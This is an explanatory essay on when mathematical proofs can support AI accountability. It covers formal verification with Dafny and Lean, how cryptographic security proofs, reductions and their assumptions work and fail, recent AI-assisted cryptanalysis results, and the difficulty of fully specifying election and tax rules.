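# Theoretical guarantees for AI systems: when a proof can stand in for explanation and evidence

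## What a theoretical guarantee is

A theoretical guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification under stated assumptions. Cryptographers offer such proofs for encryption schemes, and programmers offer them, less often, for software. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) lists an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack among the larger programs that have one. Producing such a proof for a program or a machine is called formal verification, and another program usually checks the proof step by step.

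Guarantees for AI systems matter partly as a means of accountability, the ability to establish whether someone broke a rule and who must answer for it. In 2017, lawyers and computer scientists were arguing over whether the European Union's new data protection regulation gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kortz (2017) asked when the law should demand explanations from AI systems in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, written for a working group at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. In the Center's announcement of the paper, Doshi-Velez called explanation "one tool" for accountability. The paper names two others, empirical evidence and theoretical guarantees.

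### Three tools of accountability

As Doshi-Velez and Kortz use the word, an explanation identifies which factors mattered in a single decision and whether changing one of them would have changed the outcome. For example, a loan applicant learns that the bank refused because of low income, and can expect a different answer once that income rises. Investigators can often learn this much about a system without examining its internals, for example by resubmitting the same application with only the applicant's race changed. But engineers have to plan for explanation in advance. If a lawsuit depends on a factor that nobody thought to record, the system may be unable to supply it. A legal duty to explain can also lead developers to choose a less accurate system, because some accurate systems can't be reduced to factors that a person can follow.

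Empirical evidence describes a system's decisions in aggregate. It can show that an automatic landing system has fewer accidents than human pilots, or that a diagnostic tool lowers mortality, without anyone knowing why the system made a particular decision. Some kinds of discrimination show up only in aggregate. For example, a lender may approve more men than women, other things being equal, even though no single refusal looks wrong. But aggregate evidence cannot establish blame or innocence in a particular case.

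The paper gives three examples of theoretical guarantees. People trust encryption because of proofs, which themselves depend on assumptions about which computations are hard. Once people have agreed on a scheme for casting and counting votes, engineers may be able to build a system that provably follows it. A lottery is fair because it follows a set process, even though no one could fully explain why the pseudo-random numbers came out as they did. Doshi-Velez and Kortz call guarantees "a form of perfect accountability that only AI systems can provide" and hope to see more of them, but they add that a guarantee needs a very cleanly specified setting, which real settings often are not.

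None of the three examples is what most people now call an AI system. In all three, people mostly want the procedure to be followed. The following paraphrases the paper's advice on choosing among the tools.

| Tool | Suits | Does not suit |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical guarantees | Cases where people can fully formalize both the problem and the solution; the "gold standard" there | Anything they cannot formalize sufficiently, which is most cases |
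| Statistical evidence | Outcomes that people can define completely, under strict liability (whoever causes the harm pays, at fault or not); problems where society can wait for some bad outcomes and count them | Objectives that nobody can fully formalize in advance |
| Explanation | Incompletely specified problems, with unclear objectives and possibly faulty inputs | Situations where other forms of accountability are not possible |

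The "not" in the last cell is probably a slip. Read literally, the cell rules out explanation where nothing else works, but the surrounding text describes hard-to-formalize problems for which explanation might be the only tool available.

Everything in the table depends on how much of a problem people can write down. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), by Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, distinguishes uncertainty from incompleteness. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and reason about it formally. Incompleteness is a greater obstacle because part of the aim is missing from the formal problem and no one knows how large the resulting error is. Neural networks tend to have this problem. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020), by Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, reports that writing a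 complete set of requirements for a network's behavior is the hardest part of certifying it by traditional methods.

### The larger of two numbers

A very small program has all the parts of a guarantee. The tutorial for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, sets as its opening exercise a function that returns the larger of two numbers. One way to write it is:

> If a > b, return a. Otherwise, return b.

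A specification is a statement in a formal language of what a system must do or must never do. Here, with m for the result, it has three clauses, which must hold for all integers a and b:

> m ≥ a  
> m ≥ b  
> m = a or m = b

The proof takes one line for each branch of the program:

> If a > b, then m = a. So m ≥ a, m ≥ b (because a > b), and the third clause holds.  
> Otherwise b ≥ a and m = b. So m ≥ b, m ≥ a (because b ≥ a), and the third clause holds.

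This is a full specification because it determines which outputs are acceptable for every allowed input. Here, each input has exactly one acceptable output. Without the third clause it would be a partial specification, which fixes some property of the program and leaves the rest open. A Dafny reference card on a University of New South Wales course site uses this shorter version, for whole numbers from zero up, to illustrate the syntax. A function that returns a + b would meet it, because the sum of two such numbers is never smaller than either of them. The proof would be sound, but the function would be useless for finding a maximum. The Dafny tutorial gives a similar example, in which the specification for an absolute-value function requires only that the result be at least zero. The tutorial then shows that a function that always returns 0 meets this specification.

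### A thousand tests and a proof

Suppose a tester runs the function on a thousand pairs of numbers and every answer is right. If the tester drew those pairs at random from the same mix of inputs that the function will receive in use, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 3 inputs in 1,000. (A function that failed more often would have had less than one chance in twenty of passing, since 0.997 to the power 1,000 is about 0.05.) The two-line proof covers every pair, because the letters a and b in it stand for any integers.

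Testing every pair of 32-bit integers, a common size in computing, would take too long. There are 2^64 pairs, or about 18 billion billion, and testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 580 years. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, made the same calculation for a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. It had 2^54 possible multiplications, each taking tens of microseconds, so the full test would have run for over 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none. Small inputs are an exception. Two 8-bit numbers form only 65,536 pairs, so any laptop can test them all, and doing so amounts to a proof by enumeration.

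Dijkstra also saw that programs are less likely to be correct as they grow. If each of N components has probability p of being correct, the whole program is correct with probability roughly p^N. For a thousand components at 99.9% each, that is about 37%. His remedy was to reason from the program's internal structure, as the proof above does when it takes the two branches in turn, rather than treat the program as a black box.

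Proof has a larger advantage over testing when somebody wants a fault to stay hidden. A version of the function that returns the smaller number for one secret pair would almost certainly pass a thousand random tests. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay from the team behind the proof assistant Lean, a main argument for proving AI-written code correct is that an adversary can study the test suite and plant a bug that evades it.

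### What the proof rests on

Tests have an advantage over the two-line proof because they run on a real machine. A proof is about a model, a mathematical description of a program, machine or environment. Integers in the model above have no upper limit, so the same proof works if a programmer changes the comparison to test whether a − b is greater than zero. But the new comparison can fail on a machine whose 32-bit arithmetic wraps around when a number gets too big. If a is 2,000,000,000 and b is −2,000,000,000, the difference should be 4,000,000,000, but the machine stores −294,967,296 and the program returns b, the smaller number. A handful of tests on very large numbers would find this error, which the proof cannot reveal and a thousand tests on numbers below 1,000 would miss.

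Critics raised this kind of objection with Dijkstra, who replied that anyone who proves a program correct in an ideal world should not be amazed when an imperfect machine runs it wrongly. So the person writing the proof should state from the start which properties of the machine's operations the proof takes as given. These are its assumptions. For the subtracting version, the assumption is that a − b fits in 32 bits. In Dafny, a programmer can write this as a precondition, a requirement that any code calling the function must provably meet.

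A reader can check a proof this short. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how longer ones are checked. A person or a machine writes the proof in a formal language, and a small trusted program, the proof checker, confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof. Kleppmann considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models because if the model produces nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

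The checker belongs to the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a checked proof to mean what it appears to mean. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, an essay on Lean, calls for a checker of a few thousand lines, small enough for someone to audit completely. The trusted base also includes the axioms. Lean lets users add their own axioms, even false ones, and skip a proof with the command "sorry", so the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* advises listing the axioms behind a finished proof and accepting only three standard ones. The model and the specification are part of the base too. If a hostile party may have supplied the proof, the Lean manual recommends writing the theorem separately in a trusted environment and using a tool to confirm that the proof establishes exactly that theorem. Anyone who cares about the running program, and not just its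 source text, must also trust the compiler.

*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* describes a larger example with the same parts. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organization that develops Lean, had the AI model Claude rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean as an experiment. Claude then proved that compressing any data and decompressing the result returns the original, at every compression level. The theorem assumes that the data are smaller than 1,024³ bytes, about a gigabyte, a limit Claude chose because it was enough to finish the proof. The specification is partial, because a pair of functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. The proof is also about the Lean version, while the copies in daily use are in C. The Lean version passed the C library's existing tests, so anyone running the C code is relying on empirical evidence that the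 two versions behave the same way.

### Meeting the specification, choosing it, answering for it

A theoretical guarantee proves only that a system meets its specification. People often confuse this with two other claims, that the specification is the right one and that someone is accountable for the result.

Suppose a housing office uses the function above to award an apartment to whichever of two applicants has the higher priority score. The program is provably correct, but when the scores are equal, the comparison a > b fails and the second applicant always gets the apartment. The three clauses fully specify the result for numbers, because equal numbers are interchangeable. Two applicants with equal scores are still different people, and the clauses don't specify which of them should get the apartment. The proof also doesn't show whether the score measures need.

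Lecture notes from MIT define "specification risk" as the danger that a formal statement differs from what its author meant. They assign that risk to people, since a checker can confirm only the statement it is given. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to shift to specification as proofs become easier to produce. Part of that difficulty is a matter of care and expertise, and attempting a proof can help by exposing hidden assumptions. But people may also disagree about values, because the specification of a voting system or a medical device includes choices about who should bear which risk. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* acknowledges that writing those choices down formally makes them open to audit but does not resolve them.

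The family that did not get the apartment may want accountability, which Beaudouin and colleagues define as the ability to make someone answerable for their actions. They also cite the OECD's definition, which places the onus for a system's proper functioning on the appropriate organizations or individuals. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) adds corrective action after harm. Under any of these definitions, a theorem is at most one input to accountability. Those who might have to answer include developers, data providers, model providers, the organizations that deploy a system, its users and its regulators (*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, 2026).

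A guarantee can still narrow the search for what went wrong. If a system with a valid proof does what its specification forbids, then an assumption was false, the model did not match the machine, or something else in the trusted base was wrong. The proof implies only that at least one of these failed, so the essay on Lean overstates the case when it says an auditor will know exactly which assumption failed. Finding the person responsible also takes records that the proof does not contain. "Perfect accountability" therefore fits the lottery better than the housing office. Participants in a lottery have already accepted the procedure as the standard of fairness, so proof that the operator followed it answers most complaints. In other settings, it is still unclear how much a proof that a system meets its specification helps to show that the specification was right, or to establish who must answer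 for it if it was wrong.

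## How cryptographic guarantees work and what they assume

Doshi-Velez and Kortz listed theoretical guarantees separately from empirical evidence, and their first example of a guarantee was encryption. Nearly all proofs about encryption are conditional. A typical one shows that anyone who can break the system can also solve a certain mathematical problem. Cryptographers believe the problem is hard because many capable people have tried and failed to solve it.

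### The one-time pad

The one-time pad is a cipher that needs no such belief. The sender and the receiver share a key, a secret string of random bits as long as the message. The sender combines each bit of the message with the matching bit of the key using XOR, which gives 0 if the two bits agree and 1 if they differ. The receiver recovers the message by combining the encrypted bits with the same key in the same way.

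> Message: 0110  
> Key: 1011  
> Ciphertext: 1101

An eavesdropper who sees 1101 can't rule out any message. If the message was 0000, the key was 1101, and if the message was 1111, the key was 0010. Each of the 16 possible messages fits exactly one key, and all 16 keys were equally likely, so the eavesdropper learns nothing from the ciphertext about which message is more probable. Claude Shannon published this proof in 1949. It holds against an attacker with unlimited time and computing power.

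Even this proof assumes that the key is random, secret and never reused. XORing two ciphertexts made with the same key cancels the key and leaves the XOR of the two messages, which is often enough to recover both. American codebreakers read some Soviet cables from the 1940s because the Soviets had printed duplicate pages of key. The proof also covers only secrecy. An attacker who flips a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message, and the receiver can't detect the change.

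Shannon also proved that a perfectly secret cipher needs at least as many possible keys as messages. Two people who want to exchange a gigabyte in perfect secrecy must therefore share about a gigabyte of key beforehand. Practical ciphers use a key of 128 or 256 bits for any amount of data. An attacker with unlimited time could try every key, so a guarantee for such a cipher can only cover attackers with limited time.

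### A security proof, step by step

Counter mode is a common way to encrypt long messages with a short key. It uses a block cipher, a function that scrambles one block of n bits into another under a secret key. For AES, the most widely used block cipher, n is 128. The sender encrypts the counter values 1, 2, 3 and so on with the cipher and XORs the results with the message, as if they were a one-time pad. The sender must never use the same counter value twice under the same key.

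A proof of security starts by defining security as a game between an attacker and a referee:

1. The referee picks a random key and secretly flips a coin.
2. The attacker submits messages of its choice, q blocks in all.
3. On heads, the referee returns the real ciphertexts. On tails, the referee returns random bits of the same length.
4. The attacker guesses whether the answers were real.

The attacker's advantage is the probability that it answers "real" on heads minus the probability that it answers "real" on tails. Blind guessing has an advantage of 0, and always being right has an advantage of 1. The definition is demanding because an attacker can gain an advantage from any pattern it detects, even one that would not help it read a message. If no attacker can do much better than guessing, the ciphertext reveals practically nothing except its length.

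The assumption is that no program with a realistic amount of time can tell AES under a secret key from a random permutation with an advantage above some tiny number ε. A random permutation is a table chosen at random from all those that pair each possible input block with a different output block.

The proof then connects the game to the assumption by a reduction, a method for turning any successful attacker into a solver of the hard problem. If someone has a program A that does well in the game, we can use it to build a second program, B, that tries to decide whether a sealed box contains AES or a random permutation. B runs A and plays the referee. Whenever A submits a message, B feeds the next counter values into the box, XORs the outputs with the message, and hands the result to A. If A answers "real", B answers "AES".

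When the box does contain AES, A sees exactly what it would see in the real system. When the box contains a random permutation, A sees almost a one-time pad. The only difference is that a permutation never gives the same output for two inputs, whereas random blocks sometimes repeat. Among q blocks there are about q²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2^n, so a repeat has a probability of at most about q²/2^(n+1). Apart from that difference, A has nothing to go on. Therefore:

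> A's advantage ≤ ε + q²/2^(n+1)

This is a concrete bound, and an engineer can put numbers into it. The table leaves out ε.

| Block size n | Blocks q under one key | Amount of data | q²/2^(n+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 2^40 | 18 terabytes | 2^-49, about 1 in 560 trillion |
| 128 bits | 2^64 | 295 exabytes | 1/2 |
| 64 bits | 2^20 | 8 megabytes | 2^-25, about 1 in 34 million |
| 64 bits | 2^32 | 34 gigabytes | 1/2 |

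A bound of one half means that the proof no longer guarantees much, not that an attacker can read half the messages. In this case, an actual attack comes close to the bound. An attacker who submits 2^32 blocks of zeros and answers "random" if an output block repeats has an advantage of about 0.39 against a 64-bit cipher.

Repeats also make practical attacks possible. In 2016, Bhargavan and Leurent attacked web connections encrypted with Triple DES, a cipher with 64-bit blocks. The connections used another mode, in which a repeated ciphertext block reveals the XOR of two message blocks. They recovered a secret login cookie from about 785 gigabytes of traffic in under two days. NIST, the US standards agency, then limited Triple DES to 2^20 blocks per key and disallowed it for new encryption after 2023.

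### Reducing to factoring

The counter mode proof relies on the hardness of a problem about AES. Some other proofs rely on problems, such as factoring, that mathematicians studied long before anyone built a cipher on them. In 1979, Michael Rabin proposed encrypting a number by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by N, where N is the product of two secret primes. He proved that anyone who can reliably undo the squaring can factor N.

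Suppose a machine finds square roots modulo N = 77. We pick a number at random, say 10. Its square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77, and we give the machine 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 23 (10, 32, 45 and 67). The machine receives only the remainder, so its answer can't depend on which of the four we picked. If it returns 32, we subtract 10 to get 22. The greatest common divisor of 22 and 77 is 11, a factor of N. The answer 45 also works, because 45 − 10 = 35 shares the factor 7 with 77. The answers 10 and 67 don't give a factor, so each attempt succeeds half the time, and a few attempts are almost sure to factor N.

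RSA, the best-known public-key system, has no such proof. Anyone who can factor N can break RSA, but nobody has shown that breaking RSA requires factoring. Cryptographers therefore assume separately that the RSA problem is hard. They use the same combination of game, assumption and reduction for other tools, including commitments, which fix a value while hiding it, and zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a statement without revealing the secret data behind it.

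### When the definition is too weak

Rabin's reduction can also serve as an attack. If an attacker can send numbers to a device that decrypts them and returns the square roots, the attacker can follow the steps of the proof to factor N. The guarantee therefore depends on which powers the definition gives the attacker. Breaking the scheme is as hard as factoring for someone who only eavesdrops, but easy for someone who can have chosen ciphertexts decrypted.

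One version of SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote machines, failed for this reason. In 2002, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre proved several repaired versions of its encryption secure. In their definition, the attacker submits complete ciphertexts and learns whether the receiver accepts them. But real network traffic arrives in pieces. An SSH packet begins with an encrypted length field, which the receiver decrypts to learn how many bytes to wait for before it checks that the packet is authentic.

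Albrecht, Paterson and Watson exploited this in 2009. They put a captured block of ciphertext at the start of a new packet and sent the receiver more bytes until it reported an error. The number of bytes revealed the packet length that the receiver had read, which gave them 32 bits of the original message. The attack succeeded only about once in 2^18 (262,144) attempts, and each failure broke the connection. Even so, one of the versions that the 2002 proof covered was vulnerable. The theorem was correct, but its definition of security left out the ability to deliver data in pieces, which every network attacker has. In 2010, Paterson and Watson wrote a definition that includes this ability and proved that SSH in counter mode meets it.

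### When an assumption falls

SIKE was a method for two parties to agree on a secret key, designed to resist quantum computers. Its security depended on the difficulty of finding a secret map between two elliptic curves, a problem Jao and De Feo had introduced in 2011. Each party also had to publish where its map sent certain points. In July 2022, NIST advanced SIKE to a further round of its competition for new standards. Later that month, Castryck and Decru used those extra points and a theorem from 1997 to recover a secret key in about an hour on a single processor core.

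SIKE's security proof remained valid, but it gave no assurance of security because it relied on a false assumption. The attack broke SIKE and every scheme that published the same kind of points. It did not solve the general problem of finding a map between two curves, so schemes that publish no such points survived. The attack did little practical damage. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE in web connections, but only alongside an older method, so an attacker would have had to break both.

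The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every two of the n points in a network. The textbook methods take about n² and n³ steps, and theorists had assumed that no method could lower either exponent. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both of these famous hypotheses with an algorithm, discovered by Claude, that lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Six weeks later, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different algorithm for 3SUM and extended the result to sums of any fixed odd number of terms.

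These results invalidate the premise of many theorems which state that some other problem can't be solved faster because 3SUM or shortest paths can't. The speedup for 3SUM is small. Ignoring constant factors, the new exponent saves less than 2% of the steps for a billion numbers, and the input would need about 2^1250 numbers to halve the work. No widely used encryption depends on either hypothesis, but a few research proposals rely on related assumptions. In 2019, LaVigne, Lincoln and Vassilevska Williams designed a key exchange that assumes a related problem, zero-weight k-clique, is hard on random inputs. The new algorithm also refutes the strongest form of that assumption.

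Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the two prime factors of RSA-896, an 896-bit number published as a challenge. He found them with Claude's help on September 19. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Claude adapted existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. This did not refute any assumption behind RSA. The method, the number field sieve, dates from around 1990, and cryptographers had known that it would reach 896 bits once someone used enough computing power.

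The result does threaten old keys. By the standard formula for the sieve's running time, a 1,024-bit number is about 30 times as hard to factor as RSA-896, which means roughly 900 GPU-years, or between five and six months on 2,000 GPUs. For 2,048 bits, the usual size today, the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) uses the same formula to estimate that factoring is 35 billion times as hard as for RSA-896, which would mean about a trillion GPU-years. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, also puts such keys out of reach of ordinary computers. That judgment applies to this method, and a better algorithm could change it.

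### Faster in theory, or broken in use

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a result that falls between these cases. It concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several NIST standards meant to withstand quantum computers are based on them. Designers often give their lattices extra algebraic structure to make encryption faster, and the result is a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. Its running time grows quasi-polynomially with the size of the structured components, far slower than the exponential growth cryptographers had expected.

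This result is about growth, so it reveals little about whether the standards are secure at the sizes they use. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the advantage appears only for components of extremely large degree, while the standards use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of two standards, many more than older attacks need. Larger components would help the new attack most, but these two standards reach higher security levels by adding components instead of enlarging them. NIST (2026) said that it remained confident in its standards. CIRG nevertheless expects others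 to improve the attack soon, and doesn't know whether the improvements will extend to the sizes in use.

CIRG also mentions slightly faster attacks on structured lattices using ordinary, non-quantum computers. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to determine whether a logical formula can be satisfied. So a refutation in pure complexity theory can affect cryptography, even though the 3SUM refutation hardly did.

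In a separate announcement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards or the lattice results. They have not said which systems are weak. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had already told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Its guidance lists methods to remove, including some that secure websites and sign software, but Matishak and Martin (2026) point out that it does not say anyone has broken or weakened them. It even allows 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. Outsiders can't currently tell whether the companies' findings undermine a proof that depends on an older assumption.

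### When the code does not match the model

Security proofs usually assume that the key is chosen at random. In 2006, a maintainer of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, removed some code from its copy of the encryption library OpenSSL because a debugging tool had flagged it. That code had supplied nearly all the randomness, leaving only the process number, which has at most 32,768 values on a typical system. For each type and size of key on a given kind of machine, Debian could produce only about 32,768 different keys. Attackers could compute them all in advance and try each one.

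The fault went unnoticed for almost two years because the keys looked random and worked normally, so ordinary tests didn't detect it. The program did not generate keys in the way assumed in the first line of the proof, although the reductions were correct and no one had made progress on factoring. Programmers can partly address this problem by proving that cryptographic code meets its specification, but they usually still have to assume that the source of randomness is sound.

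### The dispute over "provable security"

In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007), Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes objected to the term "provably secure". It suggests certainty to outsiders, but the theorem only relates one unproved claim to another. They also argued that published proofs are less reliable than they look. OAEP, a way of preparing messages for RSA, was published with a proof in 1994, and industry standards adopted it. In 2001, Victor Shoup showed that the proof did not establish security against chosen-ciphertext attacks, although it was widely believed to do so.

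Their most technical complaint is about loose reductions. In one signature scheme, the signer hashes a message (turns it into a random-looking number) and then applies RSA. The original reduction has to guess in advance which of the forger's hash computations will lead to the forgery. If the forger computes t hashes, the guess is right only once in t attempts, so a forger that takes t steps gives an RSA solver that takes about t² steps. If solving RSA takes 2^112 steps, a common estimate for 2,048-bit keys, the proof excludes only forgers that take fewer than 2^56 steps. In 1998, a purpose-built machine broke the DES cipher by searching through 56-bit keys in under three days. The designer would need a much larger RSA key to get a useful guarantee, but designers seldom choose larger keys to make up for a loose reduction.

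Later proofs reduced the loss. Jean-Sébastien Coron found a reduction that loses a factor of only about the number of signatures the attacker sees, and Katz and Wang removed nearly all of the rest by having the signer add a single bit. Koblitz and Menezes doubted that one bit could make a scheme a billion times as safe, and took this as a sign that looseness may reflect the method of proof rather than a weakness in the scheme. But sometimes the weakness is real. In 2011, Menezes, with Chatterjee and Sarkar, studied message authentication with many users, where the standard proof loses a factor equal to the number of users. If a million users have 80-bit keys and all authenticate the same message, an attacker can expect to find one user's key after about 2^60 guesses instead of 2^80, which matches the loss in the proof.

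Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), accusing the two of philosophical errors and of misunderstanding a quarter century of theory. Ivan Damgård was milder, and asked both theorists and practitioners to think harder about what a security theorem means in practice. There was less disagreement about the name itself. Mihir Bellare, a leading author of security proofs, had written in the 1990s that one doesn't really prove a scheme secure, and that he sometimes preferred the term "reductionist security".

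The OAEP case supports both sides. A flawed argument went uncorrected for seven years while companies relied on it. But Shoup could find the flaw because the claim was precise, and other cryptographers soon gave a correct proof for OAEP with RSA. The older method that OAEP was meant to replace had no proof. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to decrypt its messages by sending a server about a million altered ciphertexts and noting which ones it rejected. Koblitz and Menezes are right that a buyer should not take "provably secure" to mean "secure", and that a theorem without its numbers may guarantee nothing at the key sizes in use, but neither point is a reason to prefer a scheme without a proof.

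### Failed attacks as evidence

Encryption therefore depends on empirical evidence, but the proof changes where that evidence is needed. Reductions let thousands of protocols rely on a few problems, so researchers can concentrate their attacks on those, and each protocol doesn't need its own long history of surviving attacks. AES has no reduction to an older problem. People trust it because it won an open competition and has since survived more than two decades of attempts to break it. Those attempts still yield partial results, such as an AI model's improved attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher (Green, 2026, *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*). Such attacks help show how much safety margin the full cipher has.

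A thousand random tests could put a limit on the failure rate of the function that returns the larger of two numbers. Failed attacks can't do the same for a hardness assumption. Attempts to factor large numbers, for example, aren't a random sample of all possible ideas for factoring, so we can't use fifty years of failed attempts to calculate the probability that the next idea will fail.

The number of years a problem has gone unbroken is also a poor measure of how hard people have tried to break it. The problem behind SIKE stood for 11 years, but the theorem used to break it was older than the problem, and few people knew both the cryptography and the mathematics behind the theorem. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, raises a similar worry, saying the NSA's advice surprised him because the new algorithms are all relatively young. Goldwasser (2026),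 in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that confidence should come from withstanding rigorous scrutiny and adapting to discoveries, not from an absence of attacks.

AI models can now scrutinize cryptographic systems extensively in a short time. Anthropic reported no improved attack on mainstream lattice systems without the extra structure, and CIRG counts this as "meaningful evidence" for their security. The strength of this evidence depends on how thoroughly the models searched for attacks, so CIRG asks AI companies to publish which attacks they tried, which systems withstood them, and how much effort went into each.

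Secrecy distorts the record in the other direction. By 1974, IBM's designers knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful technique for attacking block ciphers, but they kept it secret at the NSA's request. Until academic researchers published it around 1990, a cipher could have no publicly known attacks and still be easy for a few people to break. Anthropic and OpenAI are now withholding their methods to give defenders time to replace the affected systems. Until they publish, a lack of known attacks on an older system is weaker evidence of its security than it was a year ago.

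## Deciding whether a problem can be fully specified

Cryptographers could prove counter mode secure because they had already agreed on a game that defines "secure". Most problems come without such a definition. Doshi-Velez and Kortz give no test for telling whether people can fully formalize a problem and its solution. In practice the problem has to meet five conditions, which a team can check before anyone writes a line of logic:

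1. People can describe the inputs and outputs in terms that the machine has access to.
2. A rule settles which outputs are acceptable for each input, so nobody has to judge individual cases.
3. Someone has listed the assumptions about the environment, such as where random numbers come from.
4. The people affected accept the rule.
5. The rule stays the same while the system is in use, or changes only on known dates.

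A rule can be a full specification in the logical sense even if people reject it or a legislature replaces it next year, and a proof about it will still be valid. But the proof won't be an adequate answer for someone who never accepted the rule, or whose case falls under the new one.

Whether a problem can be fully specified also depends on how it is stated. A bank can't fully specify "lend to people who will repay", but it can fully specify "lend to anyone who scores more than 600 points on this scorecard". Almost any problem can be replaced with one narrow enough to specify fully, so it also matters whether anyone needs the narrow problem solved.

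| Problem | What people can write down | First condition to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting a list | The output contains the same items, each no smaller than the one before | None, once the order covers every pair of items |
| Counting votes under a named rule | The arithmetic from valid ballots to seats, including ties | Defined inputs, if the machine must also decide which ballots are spoiled; otherwise the rule, if the law leaves a step open |
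| Lottery | Every ticket has the same chance, given a random seed | Listed assumptions, if nobody states where the seed comes from |
| Tax or benefit formula | The amount due, given facts that an official has recorded | The rule, in gaps such as leap days; then stability |
| Credit scoring | The points on a scorecard | The rule, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid |
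| Recognizing a pedestrian | Distances that the car must keep | Defined inputs, because nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels |
| "Do no harm" | Particular limits, such as a maximum dose | Defined inputs and outputs, and then all the others |

Even sorting names involves choosing an alphabetical order. German dictionaries file ö with o, while Swedish ones put it after z, so a list sorted correctly for Swedish readers may be out of order for German readers.

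A lottery program can't produce randomness by itself, so its specification has to assume a random seed. The requirement that every ticket be equally likely to win is stricter than it looks. Suppose a program picks one of 100 tickets by drawing a random number from 0 to 255 and keeping the remainder after division by 100. The remainders 0 to 55 can each arise in three ways and the others in only two, so 56 of the tickets are 50% more likely to win than the other 44. Players would probably never notice, but an attempt to prove the lottery fair would fail at this step.

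### Who won the election?

A proof about vote counting needs an agreed scheme, and it can be hard to tell whether people have agreed on one. Italian law divides 245 seats in the Chamber of Deputies among parties and coalitions according to their national vote, then spreads those seats over 27 constituencies. In each constituency, a party first gets the whole number of seats that its votes earn. The leftover seats go to the parties with the largest remainders, except those that have already reached their national total. The law doesn't specify when officials should check whether a party has reached that total.

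Suppose North and South each have one leftover seat, and party X has the largest remainder in both. X and Y are each one seat short of their national totals. If officials fill the seat in North first, X takes it and reaches its total, so the seat in South goes to Y. If they start in South, X wins there and Y wins in North. Each party gets the same number of seats either way, but different people enter parliament.

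*One Vote, Several Parliaments* (Coppola, 2026) measured the effect using the real votes of September 2022. Under this constituency-by-constituency reading, reversing the order replaced 6 deputies with 6 others, and 1,000 random orders produced 560 different outcomes. In 29% of those orders, no rule in the text could assign the last one or two seats. In another 9%, the party totals changed too.

Officials use a different reading. They exclude only parties whose whole seats already fill their allotment, hand out all the leftover seats, and then move any surplus to parties that fell short. The order of the constituencies no longer matters, except in ties that the law settles by drawing lots. This reading elects four people who would lose under the other one if the constituencies were taken in the order of the official worksheets. Coppola's program for the officials' reading matched the official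 winners by name in 389 of 391 seats. The other two are among four seats that a Chamber committee placed under investigation in 2025.

Coppola doesn't claim that a court would accept every reading. A result that depends on an arbitrary order fits badly with the principle that votes are equal, so a court might well find that only the official reading is lawful. But that choice then rests on manuals and past practice, so anyone writing the specification needs those as well as the statute. The gap is hard to see until somebody tries to run the procedure, because each clause of the Italian law is clear on its own.

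Coppola describes a similar gap in Australia. The law for some local elections in New South Wales left it unclear which transfer of votes counted as the "last" when several candidates won at once. The official specification contradicted itself on this point, and certified software that used the defective reading changed the outcome of a council election.

All this arithmetic starts from votes that officials have already accepted. They first have to decide whether a mark on paper counts as a vote, which often takes judgment. In Florida in 2000, counties used different standards for partly punched ballots in a presidential election decided by 537 votes.

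### Statutes as code

Tax and benefit rules are already close to algorithms, and several governments have begun to write some of their rules as code. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), New Zealand started the practice in 2018, the same year Denmark began requiring new legislation to be "digital-ready". New South Wales turned a regulation on community gaming into code in 2020, and the French public finance administration has coded parts of its tax law in the Catala language.

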